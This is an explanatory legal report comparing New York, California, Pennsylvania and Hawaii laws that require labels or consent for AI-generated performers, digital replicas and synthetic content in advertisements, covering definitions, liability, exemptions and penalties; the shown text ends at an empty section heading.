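# State laws on disclosing AI in advertisements after California's SB 1050

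## What the laws regulate: AI-made people, copies of real people and other AI content

Four states have enacted laws on how businesses use AI to make the people, voices or pictures in advertisements: New York in December 2025, Hawaii in July 2026, California in September 2026 and Pennsylvania in October 2026. All four allow AI in advertising, but New York, California and Pennsylvania require a label in certain cases, and Hawaii requires the permission of any real person whom an ad realistically imitates.

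False advertising has long been unlawful under state law and the rules of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. Generative AI means systems that produce new images, sound, video or text resembling their training data. It has made realistic fakes "drastically cheaper and easier to produce", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *False advertising* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became California's law. The committee also pointed out that California already had law on the artificial use of a real person's image, but none on realistic images of people that match no living person.

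### Three things an ad can contain

Lil' Miquela, a fictional influencer with 2.4 million followers, has been the face of campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada. A team at the technology company Dapper Labs makes up her stories, images and captions, according to a *New York Times* report that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. The legal term for such a figure is **synthetic performer**, which means an AI-generated figure or voice that seems to be a human performer but is not an identifiable real person.

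New York and California both use the term, with slightly different definitions. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a synthetic performer is a digital asset that someone has made or modified with generative AI "or a software algorithm". The asset must also be "intended to create the impression" of a visual or audiovisual performance by a human whom nobody could recognize as a particular person. California's text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces in full, covers a "digital figure, voice, or representation" that "creates the realistic impression" of such a performance, and only if generative AI played some part in making it. So New York's wording turns on what the maker intended and California's on the effect. A voice with no body can be a synthetic performer in California but not in New York. And a lifelike figure drawn with older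 computer graphics, with no generative AI involved, could fall under New York's wording and outside California's. (Lil' Miquela dates from 2016, well before today's image generators, so the question is not idle.)

An AI-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness is usually called a **digital replica**. IHPL (2026), a health policy institute at Loma Linda University, described a typical case, a health ad that appears to feature a real clinician who never endorsed the message. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "digital imitation" and defines it narrowly. The copy must draw on the identifying characteristics of a particular real person and show that person in a recording in which they never performed. It must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would take it for authentic, so an obvious caricature of a celebrity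 would presumably not qualify.

Recognizability separates AI-made people from copies of real people. Because New York and California define a synthetic performer as somebody who is not recognizable, even a flawless AI copy of a film star does not require a label under either law. ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) gave the state's definition as "digitally-created media that appear as a real person", which a reader could easily take to include the copies of famous actors that the statute excludes. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'*, thought New York's exclusion of copies was deliberate, since other New York laws on AI do use the term "digital replica". New York's definition also closely follows one in the actors' union's contract for commercials.

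Footage of a real person that has been heavily altered with AI is harder to classify. Suppose an agency films a little-known model and alters the footage with AI until nobody can tell who she is. An early draft of California's bill excluded any figure "based on" or "derived from" an identifiable person, so it probably would not have covered her. The enacted text has only the recognizability test, so it probably does. For New York, Loeb & Loeb called the treatment of heavily altered performances uncertain and expected regulators and courts to settle it. In the firm's view, ordinary retouching, color correction or noise reduction on footage of a real performer would not create a synthetic performer.

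Then there is AI content with nobody in it. In the autumn of 2026 people in Philadelphia accused several local restaurants of using AI-generated pictures in their signs, social media posts and ads, as the city's public radio station reported in WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026). Some of the restaurants denied it. A picture of a sandwich that no kitchen ever made contains no performer and copies no one, so the laws of New York, California and Hawaii have nothing to say about it. Pennsylvania's does. Its term is **synthetic content**, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Pennsylvania AI ads law*, reported as an image, video, audio clip or text that AI has generated or significantly modified. (The act then exempts content that consists only of text, so an AI-written slogan on its own needs no label.)

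Synthetic content is the broadest of the three categories and includes both invented spokesmen and copied celebrities. The laws differ less in their definitions than in their **triggers**, the legal term for the facts that make a duty apply. New York's duty applies whenever the performer is present, whether or not the ad misleads anyone. The law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) singles this out as notable. Pennsylvania's duty covers synthetic content only when it creates a false impression about the "nature, origin or authenticity" of the goods or services.

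New York and Pennsylvania appear to require labels for different kinds of AI content. If a furniture ad shows an AI-generated woman on an accurately photographed sofa, New York requires a label, but Pennsylvania probably does not. If the ad has no woman but uses AI to make the sofa's cheap veneer look like solid walnut, Pennsylvania probably requires a label and New York probably does not.

### Telling the audience and asking the person

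The four laws impose two kinds of duty. **Disclosure** means telling the audience how the advertiser made all or part of the ad. The usual standard is a "clear and conspicuous" notice, one that an ordinary viewer or listener would notice and understand in the medium where the ad runs. **Consent** means getting permission from the person whose face or voice the advertiser copies, before the ad appears. Hawaii requires express, written permission from the individual or an authorized representative.

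Requiring consent is an older idea than requiring labels. It comes from the **right of publicity**, a person's legal right to control the commercial use of his or her name, voice and likeness. In California, anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to sell something without prior consent is liable for the resulting damages. New York's provisions are in its Civil Rights Law, and the new labeling statute doesn't change them.

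There is no single national rule. In *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026), Laura Protzmann, an attorney at the American advertising industry's self-regulatory National Advertising Division, called the state laws inconsistent and a poor fit for many of the harms that replicas cause. Copyright generally does not protect a voice, a facial structure or a set of mannerisms. The US Copyright Office proposed a federal right against unauthorized replicas in 2024, but only Congress can create one.

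Even a clear label does not make consent unnecessary. Suppose the words "AI-generated" stay on the screen while the copy of the real cardiologist from the earlier example recommends a supplement. The label informs viewers and partly protects the doctor's reputation, because they are less likely to believe the endorsement. But the ad still uses the cardiologist's likeness to sell a supplement without permission or pay. Hawaii's statute counts "the misappropriation of identity for commercial gain" as a harm in itself, alongside reputational injury, financial loss and emotional distress, and a label does not remove that harm. A Hawaii State Legislature (2026) committee report on the bill warned that companies could place imitations of performers, workers or private individuals in commercials "without consent, compensation, or credit", which threatens people who earn a living from their likeness.

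An ad can still need a disclosure when the person it copies has consented. An actor may license her face to a cosmetics company, which then generates a video of her skin clearing up after a week of using a cream she has never tried. Customers can complain that the video misled them, and the actor cannot waive that complaint on their behalf. Protzmann likewise argues that a replica in a product demonstration can break advertising law even when the person copied has agreed to it. A law that relied on consent alone would not cover Lil' Miquela or the imaginary sandwich, because there is nobody whose consent an advertiser could seek.

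Legislators have separated the duty to disclose from the duty to get consent. Hawaii's bill at one stage contained both, but in April 2026 a conference committee, which reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill, removed two disclosure requirements and kept the consent rule (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026).

Neither duty depends much on whether an ad is true. If a virtual influencer claims to be human, an "AI-generated" caption does not make the claim honest; as Protzmann argues, it merely contradicts it. The same goes for an invented customer who describes her experience with a product. Pennsylvania's act preserves all other legal remedies, and Loeb & Loeb concluded in *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026) that an ad that creates a false perception still appears open to legal action, with or without the label.

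### Who is liable and who can sue

A typical ad involves an advertiser that sells the product, often an agency that makes the ad, and a **publisher** (the station, site, platform or newspaper that carries it).

All of these laws apply mainly to advertisers. New York places the disclosure duty on anyone who sells property or services commercially and makes an ad for them (Cooley, *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, 2026). The duty applies only if that person has **actual knowledge** of the synthetic performer, meaning that they in fact know about it, not just that they should have known.

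The laws are less clear about advertising agencies. New York's describes a business that advertises its own goods or services, which fits poorly with an agency working for a shoe company. California's applies to any person who creates an ad and causes a publisher to run it, which seems to include an agency that both makes and places ads. Hawaii's applies to anyone who knowingly publishes the imitation or causes its publication.

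The laws mostly don't hold publishers responsible. New York and Hawaii exempt media that carry other people's ads. California requires a publisher to act only after receiving a court order against a particular ad. In Pennsylvania, who is responsible was still an open question in November 2026, according to WHYY.

The laws differ just as much in who can bring a case. A **private right of action** lets private people, not only public officials, sue over a violation. New York's statute does not expressly create one, and the law firm McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* infers that enforcement would likely rest with the state's attorney general or another state authority. In Pennsylvania, the attorney general or a district attorney can bring a case. In Hawaii, the person copied can sue, and their estate can sue for up to ten years after their death. Hawaii's attorney general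 can also ask a court to stop an imitation that causes widespread harm.

California is the only one of the four states where a member of the public might be able to sue over a missing label. A violation of the new law also violates the state's existing False Advertising Law, which in turn allows claims under its Unfair Competition Law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that a person injured by the practice can use the Unfair Competition Law to seek an injunction and the return of money or property, but not damages, and that only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. An injured consumer could qualify, and in principle so could a competitor that lost sales, though proving that a missing label caused the loss looks difficult. The technology trade group TechNet (2026) nevertheless objected to the private right of action when it lobbied against the bill.

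### Advertisers in other states

New York can regulate what a Texas agency's client shows to New Yorkers, but not what the agency does in its own studio. Consumer-protection law generally works this way because the state's interest is in the people who see the ad, so where it was made matters little. California's text makes this connection explicit by defining a publisher as one that makes ads available to "consumers in this state".

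New York's law is less explicit about where it applies. An older rule in the same section, about dealers who hide that they are dealers, applies to ads placed before the public "in this state", but the new subdivision on synthetic performers contains no such phrase. Loeb & Loeb nevertheless wrote that the law "appears intended" to apply to any ad distributed in New York, wherever its origin, so long as New Yorkers can view it. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* likewise takes it to cover any ad distributed in the state. That is the natural reading of a consumer statute, but it comes from practitioners, not a court.

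All four laws can apply to the same video ad when a company runs it nationally. The company can make a separate version for each state, which is feasible online but inconvenient on national television, or run one version that satisfies the strictest rule on each point. Loeb & Loeb expected large advertisers to lean toward the single version, so a state law like New York's may shape marketing across the country.

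### What each state chose

New York requires a label on an ad that contains an AI-generated performer. California requires one when such a performer is prominent in the ad. Pennsylvania requires a label when AI content gives a false impression of the product, whether or not a person appears. Hawaii requires no label, but advertisers there need written consent before publishing a realistic AI copy of a real person.

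## New York: a label on AI-generated performers

New York added its rule to section 396-b of the General Business Law, a 1965 provision about dealers' ads. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8420-A* (2025) requires a business to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer it knows is in an ad it makes for its own goods or services. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for any later one. The rest of the act is mostly definitions and exemptions.

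Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, according to Regulatory Oversight, a blog by lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke. The bill tracker Plural dates the votes to June 13 and June 17, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 11, together with a law that requires heirs' consent for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. The labeling law took effect 180 days later, on June 9, 2026.

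### The definition and the union contract it resembles

New York's definition of a synthetic performer is broad. The words "created, reproduced, or modified by computer" cover altered footage as well as entirely computer-generated figures. The act defines generative AI but not the alternative, "a software algorithm", and every graphics program uses algorithms, so that part of the definition excludes almost nothing. The test is the maker's intention, so an unconvincing figure still qualifies if the maker meant it to pass for a person.

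The act also does not define the "performance" that the figure must appear to give, and a still photograph of a woman in a raincoat is not clearly one. But the media it exempts from liability include newspapers, magazines and billboards, and exempting them would have little point if still pictures never needed a label. A legal commentary on Mondaq implied the same view by advising online shops to check every product listing for AI-generated models.

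The exclusion of real people is also unclear, because it depends on the phrase "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The law firm Manatt, in *New York Synthetic Performer Law*, interprets the exclusion as covering AI copies of ordinary people as well as celebrities. Legislators surely meant this, but the statutory word is "performer", and someone who has never been in front of a camera is not one.

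Much of this language also appears in the Commercials Contract, which sets pay and conditions for union actors in American ads. SAG-AFTRA (2025), the actors' union, signed a version with the advertising industry's negotiators in May 2025. It defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset that gives the "clear impression" of a human performer. The definition applies only if the producer knows, or has reason to know, that nobody could recognize the asset as a particular real performer. It excludes digital replicas and assets with a human voice.

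The key phrase is older than the 2025 contract, so New York did not simply copy it from there. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 216-C* (2023), an unsuccessful forerunner from the 2023–24 session, already covered a performer "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". Both texts probably come from wording that the union was already using.

The statute is broader than the contract in several ways. SAG-AFTRA and the industry agreed that generative AI does not include established computer graphics and visual effects, but New York's term "software algorithm" seems to include them. The contract requires that the asset clearly create the impression of a human, while New York requires only that it be intended to. If a real actress records the lines for an AI-generated woman, the figure is not a synthetic performer under the contract, but New York still requires a label.

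New York's statute omits all of the union contract's terms about money. The contract bars producers from using synthetic performers mainly to save money on actors. A producer who puts one in a commercial alongside a human lead must pay the union's benefit plans one and a half times an actor's session fee, plus any use fees. If the commercial has only synthetic performers, the producer and the union negotiate the payment. A producer who creates a synthetic performer by using an actor's name or picture in the prompt must get that actor's consent and pay at least a minimum fee. The statute does not require that consent either. A company outside the union contract can replace its whole cast to cut costs and comply with section 396-b by adding a caption that discloses the synthetic performers.

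### Who must label, and what they must know

The duty fits advertising agencies poorly, which could leave a gap. If a furniture chain hires an agency to make an ad, the agency does not deal in sofas, and the chain arguably does not make the ad. Read literally, the statute might cover neither, though a court would be reluctant to accept that.

Practitioners assume that agencies are covered. Manatt said the duty applies to "advertisers and agencies", and the state's broadcasters have told local stations that they must label the ads they make for clients. The old part of the section gives this reading some support, because "person" there includes a firm's "agent or employee". An advertising agency could be its client's agent in that sense, although the 1965 legislature was thinking of dealers' staff.

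The actual-knowledge condition matters most when an advertiser buys material from someone else. Suppose the furniture chain buys a stock photo of a smiling couple who don't exist. If the seller did not mention this and the chain did not ask, the chain has no duty to label the ad, even if a careful look at the couple's fingers would have shown that they were AI-generated. The condition therefore gives advertisers a reason not to ask. The union contract applies a stricter "knows or should know" test to whether a figure is recognizable.

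Lawyers have nevertheless told clients to ask whether their ads use synthetic performers. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* recommended tighter contracts with agencies and vendors and a review step that flags such performers. This is sensible, but it also gives the advertiser the knowledge that triggers the duty to disclose. A large company would probably accept that, because if it had a policy of not asking, a prosecutor might argue that it knew anyway.

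### What the industry objected to and what it won

In the first half of 2025, the advertising industry opposed a much broader bill. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 606-B* (2025) covered voices as well as pictures, applied to a business that "makes, publishes, disseminates" an ad, and would have taken effect immediately.

The American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As) opposed the bill, as did the national associations of advertisers and broadcasters. Anderson set out the agencies' objections in *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition*. They argued that the bill's definition could cover computer animation, digital compositing, autotune, voiceovers and AI-assisted editing, none of which is inherently misleading, and that the meaning of "conspicuous" was unclear. They also said that agencies would have to make separate New York versions of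 national campaigns, and that a state law would upset the compromise on synthetic performers already negotiated in the union contract.

The objection about the contract is the weakest of these, because the contract governs what producers owe to actors and their benefit plans and gives viewers no information. The complaint about breadth was much better founded, because "software algorithm" covers decades of ordinary production work.

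Local stations receive many of their ads from networks or inside syndicated programs, and the New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Synthetic Performer Bill Amendments Help Broadcasters* called it an "impossible task" to screen them all and add labels. The association ran radio and television spots against the bill while it negotiated. A replacement bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8420* (2025), appeared on June 9, 2025, and senators amended it a day later.

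| Version | Audio-only ads | Ads for films, shows and games | Media carrying other people's ads | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.216-C (2023–24) | No exemption | No exemption | No general exemption | At once |
| A.606-B (2025) | Covered | Exempt if consistent with the work | No general exemption | At once |
| S.8420 (June 9, 2025) | Exempt | Exempt if consistent with the work | Liable only after written notice | After 180 days |
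| S.8420-A (enacted) | Exempt | Exempt if consistent with the work | Exempt | After 180 days |

The industry got most of what it wanted on who is liable and when, but very little on the definition or the meaning of "conspicuous". The definition lost the word "audio" but kept "software algorithm".

The law exempts radio and podcast ads. A television ad can show the label as a caption in a corner of the screen, but a radio advertiser would have to spend seconds of paid time reading it aloud, and radio stations were among the bill's most active opponents. The exemption is hard to defend from the listener's side, because an AI-generated voice on the radio is at least as hard to detect as an AI-generated face on television.

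An advertisement needs no label if its use of AI "solely involves the language translation of a human performer". For example, an advertiser can film an actress in English and use AI to make her speak Spanish, because a real person gave the performance. Because of the word "solely", the exemption no longer applies if the advertiser also replaces her face with a generated one. It never applies to a figure who was synthetic from the start.

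**Expressive works.** An ad for a film, television program, video game or similar work needs no label if it uses the synthetic performer in a way "consistent with its use in the expressive work". Without this exemption, a trailer for a game would need a label saying that the game's characters are not real. The statute does not require synthetic performers to appear throughout the work, so a single scene could be enough, although ABC News described the exemption as one for works that feature them throughout.

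The boundary is uncertain once an ad does more than show clips. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) raised the case of an AI-generated character who appears in a television show and then in its ad campaign, in new material that is not part of the show. Loeb & Loeb saw more risk where the performer never appears in the work, such as an invented moviegoer who raves about a film. The firm also pointed to branded content, such as a short comedy that a drinks company pays for, which could count as an expressive work or as a long ad for the drink.

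**Publishers.** Stations, newspapers, streaming services, billboard owners and other media are not liable for carrying an unlabeled ad. Online platforms also keep any protection they have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for content that others provide. The June 9 version would have made publishers liable if they received written notice of a synthetic performer and did not label or stop the ad within a short period of at most five days.

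Senators also dropped a clause prohibiting publishers from removing or altering a label. If a website now crops the label out of a video, the advertiser has apparently still complied with the law, and the website is exempt. An advertiser can reduce this risk by putting the label near the center of the picture, though few will want to.

The exemption covers any medium "by whom" an unlawful ad "is published or disseminated", with no exception for a station that made the ad itself. The New York State Broadcasters Association still told stations that they must label synthetic performers in the ads they create, which is the safer reading and better matches the purpose of the law.

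### A consumer law or a labor law

The broadcasters' sharpest complaint was that the measure was a "labor bill" that the union had presented as consumer protection. In their view, the audience loses nothing when a computer-generated figure plays a character that an actor in costume could have played, and only the truth of the sales pitch matters.

Hughes (2026), in *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI*, reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Michael Gianaris, meant it partly to protect performers from replacement. Rebecca Damon of SAG-AFTRA said that it would "mitigate performance replacement" as well as prevent deception. The official justification, which the law firm MSK quoted, is instead about a "false news narrative" and the difficulty of separating fact from fiction, which are odd concerns to raise about ads for products such as raincoats.

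The broadcasters' argument is weaker than they wanted, because viewers may reasonably care whether the person enjoying a mattress in an ad is real, even if nothing in the script is false. But the statute's design does fit a purpose that is only partly consumer protection. A pure consumer law would have had no obvious reason to leave out AI copies of real actors, which can mislead an audience just as badly. For the union, an unauthorized copy is a matter of consent and pay, which other rules already covered.

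Manatt expected some advertisers to avoid the label by making AI "twins" of real models instead. Those advertisers would then need the models' specific consent, and the union contract would require them to pay the models.

### Retouched models, crowds and Mr. Clean

Loeb & Loeb's view that routine retouching needs no label is probably right, but the law's text does not make this obvious. A catalog photo that an editor has smoothed with software is an asset "modified by computer" with an algorithm. The reason it falls outside the law must be that the model is still recognizable. If that meant an ordinary viewer had to know who she is, nearly every retouched photo in New York would need a label, because most people could not name a single catalog model.

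It makes more sense to ask whether someone who knows the model would recognize her. Under that test, retouching her skin or brightening the light would not create a synthetic performer, but putting a generated face on her body would. No court has adopted the test, and people who know her would disagree about some alterations, such as changing her jaw, age and hair color together.

Crowds are a harder problem for advertisers. The broadcasters warned that the definition covers human figures in the background as well as the main character, and nothing in the act excludes such figures. California's later law requires a label only for prominent performers, but New York's has no threshold of size or importance. A car ad starring a real driver who passes a stadium with 3,000 generated spectators would need a label if even one spectator were a synthetic performer.

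An advertiser could reply that a blurred spectator gives no "performance". The union contract treats extras as performers, which suggests that background figures can perform. But once a producer has hired 45 registered extras for a day's work on a commercial, the contract lets it fill the rest of the crowd with people who lack an extra's training and experience, so even the union does not regard every distant figure as a professional. A waiter who hands the driver a coffee is almost certainly covered. Whether spectators in the back rows of the stadium are covered depends on how broadly a court reads "performance".

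The industry's fears about stylized characters look exaggerated. The broadcasters suggested that the law could "in the extreme case" apply to Mr. Clean, the bald cartoon mascot of a cleaning product. Loeb & Loeb concluded that cartoons, animals and fantastical figures fall outside the law because nobody intends them to represent a human. The law's text supports the firm's reading, since Mr. Clean has a human shape but his makers are not trying to convince viewers that he is a real actor.

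New York's definition is hard to apply to figures between a cartoon and a photograph, such as a computer-animated family with slightly large eyes and realistic skin. It has neither the contract's "clear" nor the word "realistic", so the only guide is what the maker intended. An agency's brief would be good evidence of that intent. The ad is more likely to need a label if the agency wrote "make them look like a real family" than if it wrote "make them look like a Saturday cartoon".

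### What the label has to look like

The 2023–24 bill required advertisers only to "disclose". The 2025 versions added "conspicuously", but no version prescribed the wording, size, position or duration of the disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that courts and regulators might borrow from the disclosure standards for paid influencers.

The statute requires the disclosure to be "in such advertisement", so a notice on the company's website or behind a link is not enough. The advertiser must also disclose that the ad contains a synthetic performer, not merely that AI helped make it. The label "Created with AI" doesn't make this clear, because it could refer to the background music. "This ad features an AI-generated person" comes much closer to meeting the requirement, and ordinary viewers are more likely to understand it than the term "synthetic performer".

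Labeling may be harder for online shops than for television advertisers. A 30-second commercial needs one caption, but a clothing site may show the same generated model on hundreds of product pages, in thumbnails too small for legible text. The commentary on Mondaq advised retailers to label such images or replace them.

### Penalties and the first six months

Each fine is small for any company that can afford television ads, but the total depends on what counts as one violation, which the act does not define. Croke Fairchild listed an ad, a placement and a day as possible units and concluded that exposure in a large campaign "cannot be modeled with confidence". A retailer with 200 product pages, each showing an unlabeled AI model, would owe $1,000 if the whole campaign counted as one violation. If each page counted separately, it would owe $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the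 other 199, or $996,000 in total. Reed Smith expected the sums to grow quickly for advertisers with many campaigns and advised clients in doubt to add the label.

The act does not name an enforcer either. Croke Fairchild expected the attorney general to act under Executive Law section 63(12), which lets the office sue businesses for repeated or persistent illegality. Consumers have no express right to sue over a missing label, but the National Law Review noted that they might try to sue under General Business Law section 349, the state's broad ban on deceptive business practices. They would have to show that the ad misled people in a way that mattered and that they suffered some injury, which would be hard if the product was as good as it looked in the ad.

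At least one follow-up bill, listed on the New York State Senate's website, would rewrite both the law's definition and its labeling duty and add rules on deceptive media in political communications. A committee introduced the bill at the request of Assemblymember Rosenthal, and the Assembly referred it to its consumer affairs committee. The original duty and penalties still stood when Croke Fairchild described the law at the end of August 2026.

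Official guidance has been scarce. When the bill passed, the New York State Broadcasters Association expected state regulations that might prescribe a particular label. A year later, as the law took effect, the lawyers writing on Mondaq were still waiting for New York authorities' guidance on acceptable formats and enforcement priorities.

No enforcement case appears to have become public in the first six months, although a warning letter or settlement might have stayed private. David Donovan, the broadcasters' president, told the Associated Press in June that local stations were ready to comply, but nobody seems to have published a count of labeled ads. Compliance would be difficult to measure because an unlabeled ad may contain a real actor, an exempt copy of one, or a synthetic performer the advertiser didn't know about.

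## California's SB 1050: a label when an AI-generated performer is prominent

From January 1, 2027, California's SB 1050 requires anyone who creates an ad and has it published to label it if a synthetic performer is prominent in it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 16, 2026 at the headquarters of its sponsor, the union SAG-AFTRA. The union's chief negotiator said that SAG-AFTRA had helped write the bill's language (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026).

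The act is Chapter 246 of the Statutes of 2026 and adds section 17610 to the state's Business and Professions Code. It has no urgency clause and sets no start date, so California's default date applies. It has no exception for campaigns already running. An advertiser whose video went online in November could argue that it had finished creating and placing the ad before the law took effect, but that argument is much weaker if the advertiser buys more airtime in January.

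Legislators amended the bill four times, so analyses from the spring and early summer describe rules that they later changed or dropped.

### Who counts as prominent

Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, a synthetic performer is prominent if it does any of these things:

- appears in the foreground and demonstrates or illustrates the product or service
- delivers the narration or the sales message, on camera or off
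- illustrates or reacts to the narration or the sales message

The rule covers narration of any length, even if no performer appears on screen. An ad that shows only a real truck on a real mountain needs a label if a generated voice reads the slogan at the end.

The rule on reactions covers more than the word "prominently" suggests, because the performer does not have to be in the foreground. If a human presenter names the price of a sofa and a generated friend at the back of the room raises her eyebrows, the ad needs a label because the friend is reacting to the sales message. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, reasonably objected in its *Floor Alert* that this was "contrary to an ordinary understanding" of prominence. Jablon and Malouf (2026) did not mention reactions when they described the definition for clients in *New York Started It. California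 Looks To Be Next*, so an advertiser who relied on their summary could miss this part of the law.

AI-generated crowds came up repeatedly while the bill was in the Assembly. At a June hearing, Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association asked whether a stadium full of generated people would be prominent because it takes up so much of the screen (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A week later, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur asked about a generated crowd watching the real Jennifer Lopez. Under the final text, neither the size of the crowd nor the presence of a human star is decisive. An ad probably needs no label if generated spectators merely sit behind a car while a real driver talks about its mileage, but it arguably needs one if they leap up and cheer when the driver names the price.

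The label requirement may also apply to close-ups of a generated body part. TechNet's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), a letter from the trade group to the Assembly's privacy committee, argued that a generated hand "faithfully modeling the advertised product" should need no label. Under the final text, a hand that displays a watch is certainly in the foreground and demonstrating the product. It is less clear whether a hand alone can give the realistic impression of a human performance, but a court might well decide that it can, since advertisers pay hand models for such performances.

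Fame does not exempt a synthetic performer from the law, which excludes only figures recognizable as a "natural person". Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose debut angered Hollywood in 2025, has a social media following and has appeared in several ads, but the exclusion does not apply to her because she is not a real person.

It is less clear whether the law applies to still pictures. Its definition of an advertisement begins with "audio, video, or audiovisual" messages but also includes any "digital communication, or other representation". Its definition of a publisher refers to "an audio or audiovisual advertisement". The law therefore probably does not cover a photograph in a printed magazine, and it may or may not cover a picture of an AI-generated model on a shopping site. Newsom's office described the law as covering "any video or audio advertisement", which would exclude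 both. New York's law probably does cover still pictures.

### The label's wording and placement

A label must be "difficult to miss" and easy to understand, and a reasonable consumer must be likely to notice, read and comprehend it in the medium where the ad runs. The act sets no position, type size or duration. The bill as introduced required the label to be close to the performer and to stay up long enough for viewers to understand that the performer was not real.

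TechNet called this rigid and asked that disclosures only have to be "readily accessible". Legislators dropped the rule on placement but did not go as far as TechNet wanted. A notice behind a link is accessible but very easy to miss, so it would almost certainly not comply, and neither would two seconds of pale gray type at the end of a video.

The label's wording must be "substantially similar" to either "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The second phrase would often be false. For example, an advertiser could not truthfully use it in a car ad that shows a real driver with a generated passenger.

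Assemblymember Tina McKinnor suggested that a radio or podcast ad could end with the words "AI generated", which take about a second to say. That label is probably too vague to satisfy the final text, because both of the law's model phrases refer to the performer. A label such as "The person in this ad is AI-generated" should be close enough. But no court has ruled on how much variation the law allows, and cautious advertisers will copy one of the model phrases even if it is less clear.

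### Exemptions and the missing knowledge condition

Ads for films, television programs, video games and similar works need no label if they use the synthetic performer consistently with the work. New York has the same exemption. California also exempts ads that use generative AI solely for translating a human performer "or other accessibility features", a phrase TechNet requested. An advertiser can therefore add an AI-generated sign-language interpreter to an otherwise ordinary commercial without a label.

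Cartoons need no exemption, because they do not create the realistic impression of a human. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio, who voted against the bill in committee, asked what harm there would be if Daffy Duck endorsed a product. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, replied that the bill did not cover Daffy Duck.

Section 17610's label requirement applies whether or not the advertiser knows that the performer is synthetic. If a furniture chain's online video shows a couple from stock footage on its sofa, and the chain does not know the couple is AI-generated, the video needs a label in California but not in New York.

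The act makes any violation of section 17610 a violation of the False Advertising Law, with no further condition. The chain might still argue that the False Advertising Law, which prosecutors would use to enforce the label requirement, applies to people who knew or should have known that a statement was misleading. A judge might also look for some fault before convicting anyone of a crime. TechNet asked for a safe harbor for businesses that made a documented, good-faith decision that an ad needed no label, but legislators did not add one. California advertisers therefore have good reason to ask suppliers where their footage came from.

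Like New York's law, the act has a gap when an agency makes the ad. It applies to a person who creates an ad *and* causes its publication. Read literally, that excludes both an agency that only makes the video and a furniture chain that only buys the airtime. The original bill covered anyone who used a synthetic performer "in connection with the creation or dissemination" of an ad, but its author narrowed it in April while addressing broadcasters' concerns about liability. A court could close the gap by treating a company that commissions an ad as one of its creators.

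### What publishers must do

A publisher has no duty to inspect ads for synthetic performers or to add missing labels. Its only duty arises after a court has ruled, in this order:

1. A court finds that the ad violates the law, or orders its creator to stop publishing it. A preliminary injunction is enough, so the order can come before a full trial.
2. Someone serves the publisher with the order and with enough information to identify the ad.
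3. The publisher stops showing the ad in California and stops accepting payment for it, as soon as this is "commercially reasonable and technically feasible".

A publisher can keep running the ad until it receives the order, even if it knows the label is missing. The act also excludes companies that cannot remove an ad, such as those that only pass a signal along.

This procedure is slow for advertising. A four-week holiday campaign could easily end before a judge reviewed it, and the resulting order might not cover a new version with a different generated actor. The publisher's duty will matter most for ads that stay online for months.

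A radio station that writes and records a commercial for a local car dealer is in a different position because it created the ad as well as aired it. California's text does not protect the station, though New York's exemption for media might.

### Prosecutors, private plaintiffs and penalties

Section 17610 contains no penalties of its own and relies on those in the False Advertising Law and the Unfair Competition Law.

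Violating the False Advertising Law is a crime. The California Legislature's short bill analysis, *SB 1050 (Ashby)*, gave the maximum sentence as six months in a county jail, a $2,500 fine, or both. Prosecutors seem unlikely to seek jail for a missing caption, so civil cases will probably matter more.

The attorney general, district attorneys and certain city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the Unfair Competition Law for an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), the court must consider, among other things, how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and how much money the defendant has.

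Like New York's law, the act does not define what counts as a single violation. TechNet warned of "uncapped per-impression penalties", one for each time someone sees the ad. If a court counted that way, an unlabeled video with 100,000 views in California would carry a maximum penalty of $250 million. A judge is unlikely to award anything near that for a missing label, and the factors courts must weigh favor much smaller sums. But TechNet's proposed cap of $25,000, equal to ten violations at the full rate, would have been trivial for a national advertiser.

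Private plaintiffs face a harder test. They must show that they suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the violation.

A shopper might pay $60 for a raincoat after watching a video of an unlabeled AI-generated model wearing it, and find that the coat fits, looks the same as in the video and keeps out the rain. She would have to show that she would not have bought it, or would have paid less, if she had known the model was AI-generated. Some shoppers might truthfully say so, but many would struggle to prove it.

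The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) predicted that public prosecutors would bring almost all the cases. Opponents expected many private suits against wealthy companies. The committee was probably right about which cases can succeed, but even a weak claim costs money to defend, and some companies would pay to settle one. The trade groups asked for 30 days to correct a missing label before anyone could sue, but the enacted law gives advertisers no such period.

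### Point by point against New York

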